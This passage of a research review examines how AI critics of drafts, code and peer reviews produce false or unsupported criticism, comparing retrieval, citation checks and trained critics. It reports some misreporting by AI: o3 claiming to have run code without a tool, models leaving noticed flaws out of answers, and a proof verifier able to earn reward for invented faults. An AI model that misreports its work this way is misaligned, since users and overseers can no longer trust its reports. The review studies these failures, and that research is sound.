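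None of these figures measures whether the critiques were true. The model receives the retrieved text along with the critic's comments, so it can take the right answer from a document even if the comments are wrong. The version without search is also an unusual control, because Gou and colleagues kept the same prompt and had the model write its own "evidence" in place of the search results. An ordinary unaided critique might do better than one based on made-up evidence.

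An appendix comes closer to testing the critic itself. It compares a prompt that had ChatGPT search before judging whether its answer was right with a simpler prompt that asked for a judgment without a search.

| Correct verdicts | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITIC, with search | 73.0% | 88.2% | 76.5% |
| Simple prompt, no search | 62.5% | 83.8% | 54.0% |
| Accepting every answer | 53.2% | 86.4% | 40.9% |

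Search made the verdicts more accurate on all three sets, although on TriviaQA the critic barely beat a rule that accepts everything. The simple prompt also didn't require a written critique, so some of the difference may come from reasoning at greater length. These percentages combine false alarms with missed faults and don't cover the explanations.

On GSM8K, CRITIC corrected 117 of 363 initially wrong answers but changed 41 of 956 initially right answers to wrong ones. On HotpotQA, Gou and colleagues examined a sample of answers that scored as wrong after the search. In 10% of them, CRITIC had replaced a correct draft. Another 49% were acceptable answers that didn't match the reference. Excluding those, replaced correct drafts made up about a fifth of the errors.

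### Checking a draft by asking questions

Two other methods turn criticism into a list of questions. In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), the model writes questions that would expose errors in its draft, answers them from memory, and rewrites the draft to fit the answers. RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) follows similar steps but looks for the answers with a search engine.

Asking "When did the bridge open?" has an advantage over asking what is wrong with the draft, because it doesn't presuppose an error. But if the model generates the wrong date from memory, its answer may confirm an error in the draft or "correct" a true statement.

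Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, tried both methods with memory and with search. GPT-4o-mini corrected summaries from a set of 819 based on 2023 news stories. The dataset's makers had altered names and relationships in the summaries. One altered summary said a space telescope had helped "biologists" see distant galaxies. The evidence came from Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo, or from the news article behind the summary.

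A language model then scored the factuality of each corrected summary. A separate classifier compared the summary with the original, unaltered version and estimated the probability that they contradicted each other.

| Evidence | CoVe: factuality | CoVe: contradiction | RARR: factuality | RARR: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | 45 | 42% | 62 | 40% |
| Google snippets | 50 | 34% | 56 | 32% |
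| Bing snippets | 46 | 35% | 60 | 35% |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 42 | 41% | 49 | 40% |
| Full pages (range for the three engines) | not reported | not reported | 50–51 | 30–32% |
| Original article | 63 | 18% | 67 | 19% |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs external search, and that search improved the results of both methods, RARR and CoVe. RARR's factuality scores don't support this, because they were higher with the model's memory than with any of the three search engines. The contradiction scores were better with search, except with DuckDuckGo, which made almost no difference. When Vladika and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, Google raised RARR's factuality score from 59 to 62, but all three engines lowered CoVe's.

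RARR may have scored high when working from memory because it changed very little. The altered summaries differed from the originals by only a few words, so a method that leaves most of a summary alone will stay close to the original. The comparison doesn't include scores for the uncorrected summaries, which would help settle this.

The original article gave much better results than any search engine and more than halved the probability of a contradiction compared with memory. A user who had this article could check the summary against it directly. A search has to find the right article first, and it can return a true report about something else. In one example from the study's user survey, the original summary was about the telescope's image of a distant cluster of galaxies, but one of the corrected versions was about its image of the centre of our own galaxy.

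#### Snippets, full pages and prompts

Snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link, mostly worked better than full pages. A program split the text of full pages into passages and selected the five most similar to the question. These passages were often irrelevant, but the model still included them in the summary. The classifier's estimated probability that a corrected summary neither supported nor contradicted the original was 40–46% with full pages and 16–28% with snippets. Longer evidence also contains more unrelated material that a critic could mistake for a correction.

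The prompts affected how much the model rewrote. RARR's prompt contains six worked examples, and its corrections stayed close to the draft, while CoVe's prompt has none, and its corrections were often much longer. In one, the model wrote that the chief executive of Ozy Media had been arrested on fraud charges, then added that there was "no information or news updates" about his arrest. The model had turned its failure to find a report into a claim that contradicted the summary's first sentence.

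Twenty-five people rated ten corrected summaries from each method, giving RARR an average of 0.68 out of 1 and CoVe 0.54. The methods also differ in how they write and answer questions, so the worked examples may not account for the whole gap. Vladika and colleagues scored only the rewritten summaries and did not count how many of the intermediate answers, which served as the feedback, were false.

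### FENCE and the value of more documents

Some critics are trained to compare claims with documents. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes one called FENCE, built from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. FENCE takes a claim and a document, generates a short critique, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unverified.

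Xie and colleagues started with public datasets of claims that people had labelled. They had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, write a critique and a label for each claim, and kept the critique only if its label matched the human one. The larger model also gathered more documents about the same claims from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Xie and colleagues kept these documents only if they led the model to the same label as before.

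They tested the critic on ten datasets and measured its balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Subtracting this figure from 100% gives the average of the false alarm rate and the rate of missed faults.

| Version of the critic | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before this training | 66.4% |
| Trained on the human labels | 71.8% |
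| Trained on labels and critiques | 73.7% |
| Trained on labels, critiques and extra documents | 74.7% |

The extra documents raised balanced accuracy by one point on average. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 4.3. Even when given the relevant document, the full version had an average error rate of about 25%.

This experiment doesn't show what happens when a critic loses access to evidence, because every version received a document with every test claim. The extra documents only made FENCE's training data more varied. The larger gain from adding critiques may also be due to cleaner labels, since Xie and colleagues suggest that discarding examples on which the larger model disagreed with the human label removed many mislabelled claims.

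They also checked whether a sample of the written critiques was true, which is rare in this literature. Of 45 critiques by the larger model, 43 correctly described how the document related to the claim. This is encouraging, but the filter had already removed every critique with the wrong verdict.

In Olausson and colleagues' study, GPT-4's explanations of failed programs were wrong far more often, even though GPT-4 also had the correct verdict. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because a critic can often check whether a document supports a claim by finding the right sentence.

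### Peer reviews scored for evidence and for false claims

*ReviewGrounder* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative results on citations in criticism. It describes an automated peer reviewer that drafts a review of a scientific paper and then checks the draft. The papers are by other people, but the second stage is a grounded critique of the system's own review.

A model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on peer reviews, writes the draft. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, then does four jobs:

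- It searches the database Semantic Scholar and summarises the ten most relevant related papers.
- It compares the draft's statements about the method with the paper.
- It compares the draft's statements about the experiments with the paper's results.
- It combines these findings into a final review.

The instructions for the last job require the model to remove or fix any statement that the checks found to be false. Every major criticism must also refer to something specific, such as a section, a table, an equation or a short quotation. If the model can't find support for a criticism, it must turn the criticism into a question or a request for clarification.

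#### More evidence, but few fewer false claims

The test used about 1,300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPT-OSS-120B scored each review on eight criteria, using a checklist it had written from the paper and its human reviews. One criterion, evidence-based critique, gives up to 2 points for criticisms that refer to verifiable content in the paper. Another subtracts up to 2 points for false or contradictory claims, such as saying that an experiment is missing when the paper includes it.

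A review loses 1 point for a mild case and 2 for a severe one. The average penalty therefore limits how many reviews could have received one. If *m* is the size of the average penalty and *f* the share of reviews penalised, then

*m*/2 ≤ *f* ≤ *m*.

The last column below applies this formula to the published averages.

| Reviewer | Evidence (0 to 2) | False claims (−2 to 0) | Share of reviews penalised |
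|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 0.35 | −0.19 | 10–19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | −0.12 | 6–12% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.12 | −0.08 | 4–8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 2–4% |
| ReviewGrounder | 1.48 | −0.12 | 6–12% |

Li, Lu and colleagues compared their system, ReviewGrounder, with several others. The best of these overall was DeepReviewer-14B, a model fine-tuned to write reviews. ReviewGrounder's evidence score was four times DeepReviewer-14B's, but its penalty for false claims was only 0.07 points smaller. GPT-4.1, which wrote its reviews without ReviewGrounder, had a smaller penalty than either. GPT-4o scored almost nothing for evidence and received about the same penalty as ReviewGrounder. They say that ReviewGrounder beat every other system on every criterion, but four of the others had smaller penalties for false claims.

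A lower penalty doesn't make GPT-4.1 the more reliable critic, because a review that makes vague complaints contains few statements that could be proved false. ReviewGrounder's reviews make many specific statements, so a smaller share of them may be false even if the penalty is higher. Checking this would require counting individual claims, but the study scored whole reviews.

The two scores also overlap a little. Under the scoring rules, a serious error in the evidence should reduce the evidence score to zero, so that score isn't meant to reward merely decorative references. This works only if the scorer notices the error.

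#### Comparing the draft with the finished review

False claims fell more in a second test. Li, Lu and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter model's draft with the finished review on about 1,700 papers from other conferences. The average penalty shrank from −0.51 to −0.11. By the same formula, the share of penalised reviews fell from 25–51% to 6–11%.

This is better evidence that checking a draft against documents helps, because both sets of reviews came from the same first-stage model. However, the second stage also uses a far larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which could reduce errors by itself. Li, Lu and colleagues did not test that model as a reviewer on its own, which would have shown how much the searches and checks added.

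When a small model, Qwen3-8B, replaced the original model and the rest of the system stayed the same, the evidence score fell from 1.48 to 0.15, and the penalty for false claims grew from −0.12 to −0.21. The small model had the same kinds of documents and the same instruction to cite them, but it made little use of either.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-OSS-120B produced the final reviews, the checklists and the scores, and may favour its own way of writing. The prompt for the final review also lists the eight general criteria on which the scorer judges the review. Human experts who rated ReviewGrounder's reviews of 120 papers mostly agreed with the automatic overall scores (a correlation of 0.90). But they didn't rate the other systems' reviews, and the published correlation doesn't cover false claims separately.

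#### Which documents helped

Removing parts of the system showed that the paper under review was the most useful document. Without the literature search, the overall score fell only from 10.77 to 10.66 out of 14. It fell to 10.02 without the step that checks the draft against the paper's own results. These scores measure overall quality, so they don't show which step removed the most false claims.

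A reviewer that relies on the paper also inherits the paper's errors. When Li, Lu and colleagues inserted invented claims, such as fake record results, into 100 papers, the reviews contained considerably more errors, and the average penalty for false claims grew from −0.17 to −0.41. The reviews still looked well supported, with the evidence score falling only slightly, from 1.63 to 1.50.

#### The reviewers who did not exist

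The paper compares two reviews of a study of efficient attention, a component of language models. The one by DeepReviewer contains the phrase "As reviewer 1 correctly pointed out" and later credits criticisms to reviewers 2 and 3. The model's input contained no other reviews, so it had invented all three reviewers.

One criticism that DeepReviewer attributed to reviewer 3 was that the paper didn't specify the size and layout of a small neural network in its method. ReviewGrounder made the same criticism but cited the section that introduces the network. The criticism may be correct even though DeepReviewer invented the reviewer. DeepReviewer had also read the paper, so it could have cited the same section instead.

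ReviewGrounder's final criticism of the same study is that it should discuss two related methods. For this, ReviewGrounder cites "Related-work summaries", which are its own internal notes. This satisfies the instruction to give a citation, but the study's authors can't use it to check the criticism because they can't see the notes.

### Does the citation requirement itself help?

ReviewGrounder combines a citation requirement with a larger model, a literature search and two rounds of checking, so its results can't show what the requirement contributes. LangChain's tutorial agent also has to cite sources, but the tutorial reports no comparison. A brief literature search found no experiment in which two critics get the same drafts and documents but only one has to cite evidence.

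In *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation*, Lu, Qu and Gurevych (2026) used a similar design but varied whether the reviewer received a human verdict. They gave 13 automated reviewers a topic and a verdict from a human review, for example that a paper's novelty was a weakness, and had them write the full comment. For comparison, they gave the reviewers the same prompt without the verdict. Another language model judged the comments written with the verdict more technically accurate 51% of the time and those written without it 42% of the time, on average.

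The results varied greatly between models. GPT-OSS-20B won 26% of these comparisons with the human verdict and 65% without it, while a version of Llama 70B won 76% with it and 20% without. A human verdict is a kind of external evidence, but it supplies only a conclusion, so a model may invent facts to justify it.

Research on ordinary answers suggests that asking for citations can do harm when the model has no documents. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models. When the prompt did not ask for sources, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, so all the invented references came from prompts that did ask. A critic asked for citations might also add a false source to an otherwise true criticism.

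Giving the critic documents should reduce this risk because it then has real sources to cite, but those sources may still not support the criticism. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) cites earlier research on legal tools, which found that retrieving documents before answering reduced the number of wrong or poorly supported answers but did not eliminate them.

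ReviewGrounder's rule instructs the model to ask a question when it finds no support for a criticism, and this may matter more than the citation requirement. A model that must cite something for every criticism may overstate what a weak source supports. Asking "Did you test longer inputs?" lets it raise the same point without asserting anything false. An experiment on required citations should therefore test the requirement with and without this option, and count false criticisms separately from false sources.

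## How can a critique that cites evidence still be false?

A critique that cites evidence can be false because the evidence doesn't exist, doesn't support the criticism, or leaves out something that would refute it. The critic may also have tried to run a check, failed, and written its comments as if the check had worked. A program can catch invented references by comparing them with a record of what the critic retrieved. The other errors are harder to catch because someone has to compare the criticism with the evidence.

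### Evidence that does not exist

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), a report by the research lab Transluce, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in a smaller model, o3-mini, when they told it to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and report the result. They argue that the reasoning text of such models often shows that the false claim is deliberate. A critique that reports the result of a test that never ran is confabulated feedback, whether or not the model made the claim deliberately.

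A log of the critic's actions can expose such claims. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a model that reviews scientific papers. The model searches an index of about 593,000 computer science papers and then writes a review with a list of references. A program checks that the title and identifier of every reference match a paper in the search log. If any don't, the whole run receives a penalty of −1, regardless of how many don't match.

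The table below shows the average score on this check for the trained model InternReviewer and four other models with the same search tool. The published averages suggest that a review with no bad references scores +1. If so, an average score of *s* means that (1 − *s*)/2 of the reviews failed the check.

| Reviewer | Average score | Implied share of reviews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (InternReviewer before training) | −0.82 | 91% |
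| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.78 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −0.66 | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.46 | 73% |
| InternReviewer | 0.86 | 7% |

Citing a real paper from memory without retrieving it counts as a failure, just as inventing one does. The high failure rates therefore don't mean that the other models invented references in most of their reviews. Only InternReviewer had trained under this rule, so its improvement combines inventing fewer papers with citing fewer real ones from memory.

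The check also doesn't test whether a reference supports the criticism. Suppose the model retrieves a real paper on image compression and cites it as proof that a new method for compressing video isn't original. The review passes because the title and identifier match the log, even if the older method can't handle video. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their models still occasionally attribute claims to the wrong source. The risk is greater because the search tool returns a summary written by another language model instead of the paper itself, so a mistake in the summary can end up in the review with a valid reference.

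The program checks a criticism by comparing its citation with the log, so it cannot check a criticism that cites nothing. For example, if the model writes that an experiment has no control group when it has one, the program will not catch the error unless the criticism includes a citation.

Human readers didn't seem to penalise bad references much either. When annotators compared each model's reviews with human ones, they preferred GPT-5.2's in 90% of cases, InternReviewer's in 85% and the untrained Qwen model's in 80%. The Qwen model had the worst reference score, so a review can impress readers even if its sources fail the check.

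### Real evidence that does not support the criticism

A critic can point to the right line of code and misread it. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Atlassian, a software company whose developers use an automated code reviewer. A change to a Java program called a function named `getHeader` and logged the length of the text it returned. The reviewer described the result as an Optional, a container that may or may not hold a value, and advised the developer to call `isPresent()` on it. An Optional has an `isPresent()` method but no `length()` method, and the new code called `length()` directly on the result. The function therefore returned ordinary text, and the advice would have broken the program.

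People make the same kind of mistake. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference reviewer who accused a paper of contradicting itself and gave the line numbers of the two sentences. The reviewer said both were about the "minimax" strategy, but one was about "maximax", a different strategy. The line numbers were real, so anyone who looked them up would have found that the sentences didn't contradict each other.

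*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how often models misuse real evidence and how often they go beyond it. Eleven models received requests for recommendations, each with a planted flaw, along with data on the user's history and the available items. In one request, the user wanted a book with type larger than 12 points, but the data did not include type size. The models were supposed to notice the flaw without being asked to look for one. They were critiquing a user's request rather than their own work, but the test still shows how models handle evidence when deciding whether something is wrong.

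Three language models judged each response. They marked a response as distorted if it misstated or overinterpreted real data, and as fabricated if it relied on facts that were not in the data.

| Model | Distorted real evidence | Fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.4% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.8% | 46.2% |
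| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2% | 53.7% |

The nine newer models distorted real evidence in 22% of their responses on average and fabricated evidence in about 5%. The two Llama models, from 2024, fabricated evidence far more often but distorted it at similar rates. Fabrication may therefore have fallen faster than distortion as models improved. The comparison is uncertain because a response with both errors counts only as a fabrication, so some of the Llama models' distortions are not counted.

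"Fabricated" here also covers true claims that the data doesn't support. If a model correctly names a film's director but the director isn't in the data, the answer still counts as fabricated. Two people scored 500 of the responses and agreed with the automatic faithfulness score in about three-quarters of cases.

If distortion is now the more common error, checking that sources exist will miss most errors. A checker also has to read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the claim, and a model doing this can make mistakes. FENCE, the trained critic that compares claims with documents, had an average error rate of about 25% even when given the relevant document.

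### Missing evidence mistaken for a fault

A critic that sees only part of the work may treat whatever it can't find as missing or false. Lin and colleagues tested something close to this when they had the language model Qwen3-32B check reviews of machine learning papers. Half of the reviews were as people had written them, and a language model had inserted errors into the rest. The checker saw either the whole paper or only the passages that a keyword search had selected as relevant.

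A false alarm is when an unaltered review is flagged. The published precision and recall imply the following false alarm rates, to within a point or two.

| Prompt for the checker | Whole paper | Selected passages |
|---|---|---|
| Includes worked examples | 18% | 19% |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 17% | 30% |
| Asks for evidence for and against first | 34% | 63% |

With two of the three prompts, the checker raised far more false alarms when it had only the selected passages. It also caught more of the altered reviews, so it was more likely to flag any review, altered or not. Lin and colleagues suggest that the passages often lacked the information needed to reason through a claim. With the third prompt, which included worked examples, the false alarm rate hardly changed, so the instructions affect how a checker responds to incomplete evidence.

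InternReviewer has a similar blind spot. Su and colleagues remove the appendix and reference list from each paper before the model reads it, partly because conferences don't require reviewers to read appendices. The model can't check whether an experiment that seems to be missing is in the appendix. It also can't see everything the paper cites, so a complaint that the paper overlooks important work may be wrong. The study doesn't report how often this happens.

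Code reviewers face the same problem when they see only the changed lines. In another example from Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, a developer changed a program so that it no longer waits for the result when it looks up a user. The automated reviewer warned that an attacker could use the user's ID to insert commands into a database query (an "SQL injection"). The changed lines contain no database query, and the researchers classify the warning as a hallucination.

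The changed lines don't support the warning, but they don't rule it out either. They call a function defined in another file, and that function might build an unsafe query. Until someone reads that file, neither a critic that reports the danger as fact nor a checker that declares the code safe has enough evidence.

ReviewGrounder turns unsupported criticisms into questions, but this doesn't help if the question assumes a false fact. One human reviewer asked why a paper had set a threshold "to be 0.5 instead of 0.7 or other", when the paper had set it to 0.2.

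### Checks that failed without a mention

Sometimes a critic tries to gather evidence and can't. Suppose a reviewer runs a program's tests, but they stop immediately because a data file is missing. If the reviewer then writes "I found no problems with the import step", the developer may assume that the tests passed. The reviewer might also blame the crash on the new code and report a bug that doesn't exist. The reviewer could easily avoid both mistakes by saying that the tests had not run.

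A model can also notice a problem and leave it out of its answer. Chen and colleagues compared the reasoning text of seven models with their final answers. When the reasoning identified the flaw in a request, the answer omitted it 27% of the time, ranging from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rate was highest, at 73%, for requests that left out necessary information, such as how much weight an exercise bench had to hold. In those cases the models usually recommended something anyway.

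Checking a critique's references against a log would not catch a failed test that the critique never mentions, because there is no claim to compare with the log. To catch it, a program would have to list every command that failed and attach the list to the critique. Dixit and colleagues' program similarly listed failed actions in household tasks, but it gave the list to the agent writing the reflection. Attaching the list to the finished critique would also let the reader see which checks never ran.

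### More evidence or better-chosen evidence

Incomplete evidence may cause false alarms, but Chen and colleagues tested the effect of giving the critic less data. For 400 of their flawed requests, they removed long descriptions and irrelevant fields from the data by hand, kept whatever was needed to recognise the flaw, and ran all 11 models again.

| | Full data | Trimmed data |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that fabricated evidence | 12.3% | 10.8% |
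| Responses that distorted real evidence | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Combined score for finding, explaining and handling the flaw (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Trimming the data reduced distortion by about 6 points but fabrication by only 1.5. One reason may be that irrelevant details give a model more to misread, while it can make up facts however little data it has.

The experiment shows how much good selection could help, but not how to achieve it, because the people who trimmed the data already knew what the flaw was. To keep the evidence that a bench had no stated weight limit, for example, they had to know that the weight limit mattered. A working system would have to choose the evidence before anyone knew the flaw, and if it chose badly, it could cause the false alarms that Lin and colleagues found with selected passages.

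After adjusting for differences between the models and datasets, Chen and colleagues also found that richer data was associated with slightly more fabrication across all requests. Structured information about a business's current state, such as its opening hours, was associated with 8.8 points less fabrication and 12.4 points less distortion.

That second result may be due as much to the questions as to the structure. Only the dataset of local businesses contained this kind of information, and many of the requests in that dataset contradicted it, for example by assuming that a closed business was open. A model can check such a request by reading a single field. But the opening hours might not help it avoid inventing facts about the food.

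Longer reasoning didn't make up for poor evidence either. Chen and colleagues divided each model's responses into ten groups by reasoning length. In the group with the longest reasoning, 9.9% of answers contained fabricated evidence, compared with 2% to 5% in the other nine. Harder requests probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the long reasoning may not be what causes the fabrication.

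### Can another model filter out false comments?

A developer could have a second model remove a critic's false comments before the agent reads them. Published results for such filters seem to conflict, but they come from very different tasks and use different measures. Lin and colleagues found that specialised detectors did hardly better than chance on whole peer reviews, while Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report a score of 0.85 on code review comments.

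The code review study uses the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of false comments that the filter catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lin and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of the sound comments that the filter leaves alone. If *TP* is the number of false comments it flags, *FN* the number it misses, *FP* the number of sound comments it flags and *TN* the number it leaves alone, then

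MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect filter scores 1 on both F1 and MCC. A filter that flags comments at random has an expected MCC of about 0, but its F1 can be much higher. If half of the reviews contain errors, a filter that flags every review has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2's F1 on whole reviews was only 0.68. It caught 89% of the altered reviews but also flagged about 73% of the others, and its MCC was 0.21.

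| Checker (MCC) | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four specialised detectors | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B with selected passages and worked examples | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on planted errors | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Checking a single sentence is easier than checking a whole review, partly because a whole review gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. Reviews in this dataset average 27 sentences, and small risks add up across them, as they do across CriticAL's 24 statistics. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of sound sentences and its mistakes were independent, it would find at least one "error" in about 75% of sound reviews of average length. The evidence is also long and technical, and a single claim may depend on a table, a method and a result in different parts of the paper.

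A language model planted the errors by rewriting sentences from human reviews, and a second check rejected any version that meant the same as the original. The check confirmed that the meaning had changed, but not that the new sentence was false. For example, a reviewer's "the experiments are good" could become "the experiments are excellent", which a reasonable reader might also accept. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible.

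#### Errors in real reviews

The ranking changed when Lin and colleagues studied errors that human reviewers had made. Two experts read 1,161 reviews alongside the papers and found factual errors in 20 of them.

| Checker | Reviews with errors caught, of 20 | Other reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
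| Qwen3-32B without this training | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had no special training for this task and raised only three false alarms. The trained Qwen model caught every error, but experts had found no error in about 13 of every 14 reviews it flagged. Some of these false alarms were reviews that repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. The sample contained only 20 errors, so the catch rates are rough, but the difference in false alarms is too large to be due to chance.

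Real errors were rare in these reviews, at 1.7%, which is why so many of the flags were wrong. If 20% of a critic's reviews contained an error and the trained Qwen model's error rates stayed the same, about 53% of its flags would be right. Such a filter is therefore more useful for a critic that often confabulates. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first pass, followed by review by a person or a stronger model.

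#### Code comments and what developers liked

HalluJudge has an easier task than a checker of peer reviews. It reads one comment and the lines of code that changed, an average of 52 per set of changes. The human annotators who labelled the 143 test comments had the same rule, that every claim in a comment must have support in the changed lines, so the judge had all the evidence it needed to reproduce their labels. Both the judge and the annotators could count a true remark about code in another file as a hallucination.

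The best version of the judge used Gemini 3 and a prompt that made it argue both for and against each comment before deciding. Its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.85. If these figures describe the 32 comments that the annotators labelled as hallucinated, the judge caught about 27 of them and wrongly flagged about 5 of the other 111. That would give an MCC of about 0.80, far above any untrained checker in the peer review study.

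The figures may instead be averages over both kinds of comment. For one of the weaker versions, the published precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.64 would give an F1 of 0.69, but the paper reports 0.67, a difference that averaging could explain. If the average is weighted by the number of comments of each kind, a recall of 0.85 means only that 85% of the verdicts were right, and a judge that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time.

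Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then applied the judge to 557 comments that Atlassian's developers had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developers liked 370 of them, or 66%. Among the comments that passed the best version of the judge, the developers liked 67%. The paper describes this as good alignment, but it is almost the same as the rate without the judge.

The filter would also have removed about a third of the comments that developers liked. It rejected roughly 198 comments, and developers had liked about 130 of those, or 65% (calculated from the published percentages). Versions with GPT-5.1 separated liked comments from disliked ones slightly better, with up to 72% of the passed comments liked, but they rejected nearly half of all liked comments.

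A thumbs-up doesn't prove that a comment is true. Developers may like a false warning because it sounds careful, or dislike a correct one because it is trivial. The judge may also have rejected good comments because the evidence for them was outside the changed lines. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody checked whether the 557 comments were true.

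## Could stronger models or trained critics do as well without external evidence?

Training can make critics invent fewer faults, even when they have no tests or documents to consult. Using a stronger model has had a less consistent effect. In two 2026 studies of mathematical proofs, stronger models overlooked fewer errors but still rejected correct proofs or gave poor reasons for rejecting faulty ones. A limited search found no study that compares training a critic with giving it external evidence at equal cost.

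Many of the worst results for unaided critics come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no special training in criticism. Confabulated feedback might therefore result from weak models and poor training, and external evidence might only compensate for these. The results for gpt-4o-mini fit this explanation, since it named the right object in every reflection when it had no list of failures. If the explanation is right, critics should invent fewer faults as they improve, even when they see only the draft. External evidence should also help them less, but few experiments test whether it does.

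### CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT receives a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on each (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

Contractors created most of the training data by inserting subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT. They explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own explanations. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it found the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", and also gave it an overall rating.

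A reward model learned to predict contractors' overall rankings of critiques, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. The reward therefore reflected contractors' preferences, with no direct check that each complaint was true. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique had found the planted bug than on its other qualities, so the training may have taught CriticGPT more about finding bugs than about avoiding false complaints.

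CriticGPT produced substantially fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT. It was also more precise than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, and it caught more real bugs, so it had not improved just by making fewer complaints. The researchers estimated that matching its ability to catch planted bugs with a larger model alone would take about 30 times as much computation in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

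Both models invented more bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers made fewer comments, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. They also typically spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code and consult manuals, so their lower rate may be due partly to external evidence. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, their rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was between the human and model rates.

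One of CriticGPT's published critiques contains a useful warning and a poor one. The program was supposed to open files only inside `/safedir`, so it checked whether the file's path began with that name. The critique correctly warned that a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would pass the check. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading, and warned of possible "unintended vulnerabilities". The task did not require writing to files, and opening them only for reading is safer.

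An early version of the critic was little help with harder code. Contractors saw two solutions to a competition problem, one that had passed its tests and one that had failed, and had to pick the correct one without running either. The critic's comments did not significantly improve their choices, although external evidence, in the form of test results, had been enough to tell the two programs apart. However, the researchers had not tried giving the critic much more computation.

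### Setting the balance between missed and invented bugs

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more, because every comment is another chance to be right or wrong.

CriticGPT uses a search over possible critiques to set this balance. The method, called Force Sampling Beam Search, works as follows:

1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to select part of the answer and comment on it.
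2. The critic writes four versions, and the program keeps the two that the reward model scores highest.
3. The program adds another opening marker to each, and the critic writes four continuations of each one. This continues until there have been four rounds in total.
4. The program chooses one of the 28 resulting critiques by maximising

*score* = *R* + λ*h*

where *R* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a bonus for each passage.

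Suppose one critique has two quoted passages and a reward score of 1.5, while another has five passages and a score of 0.9. With λ at 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.7 against 1.4. With λ at 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, with 2.4 against 2.1. A developer who wants to miss fewer bugs can therefore raise λ and accept more false alarms. The study's settings produced critiques with averages of two to five passages.

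The search adds no information about the code. It relies on the reward model's prediction of which critique people would prefer, so an invented problem that would convince the contractors could still score well. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but it did not make them as precise as CriticGPT's.

### A second critic that checks whether the faults exist

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found a way for a proof checker to earn full marks for invented criticism. They were training a model, the verifier, to list the faults in a mathematical proof and give it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (a fatal flaw). If an expert gave the proof a score of *s* and the verifier predicted *s*′, the reward was

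*R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

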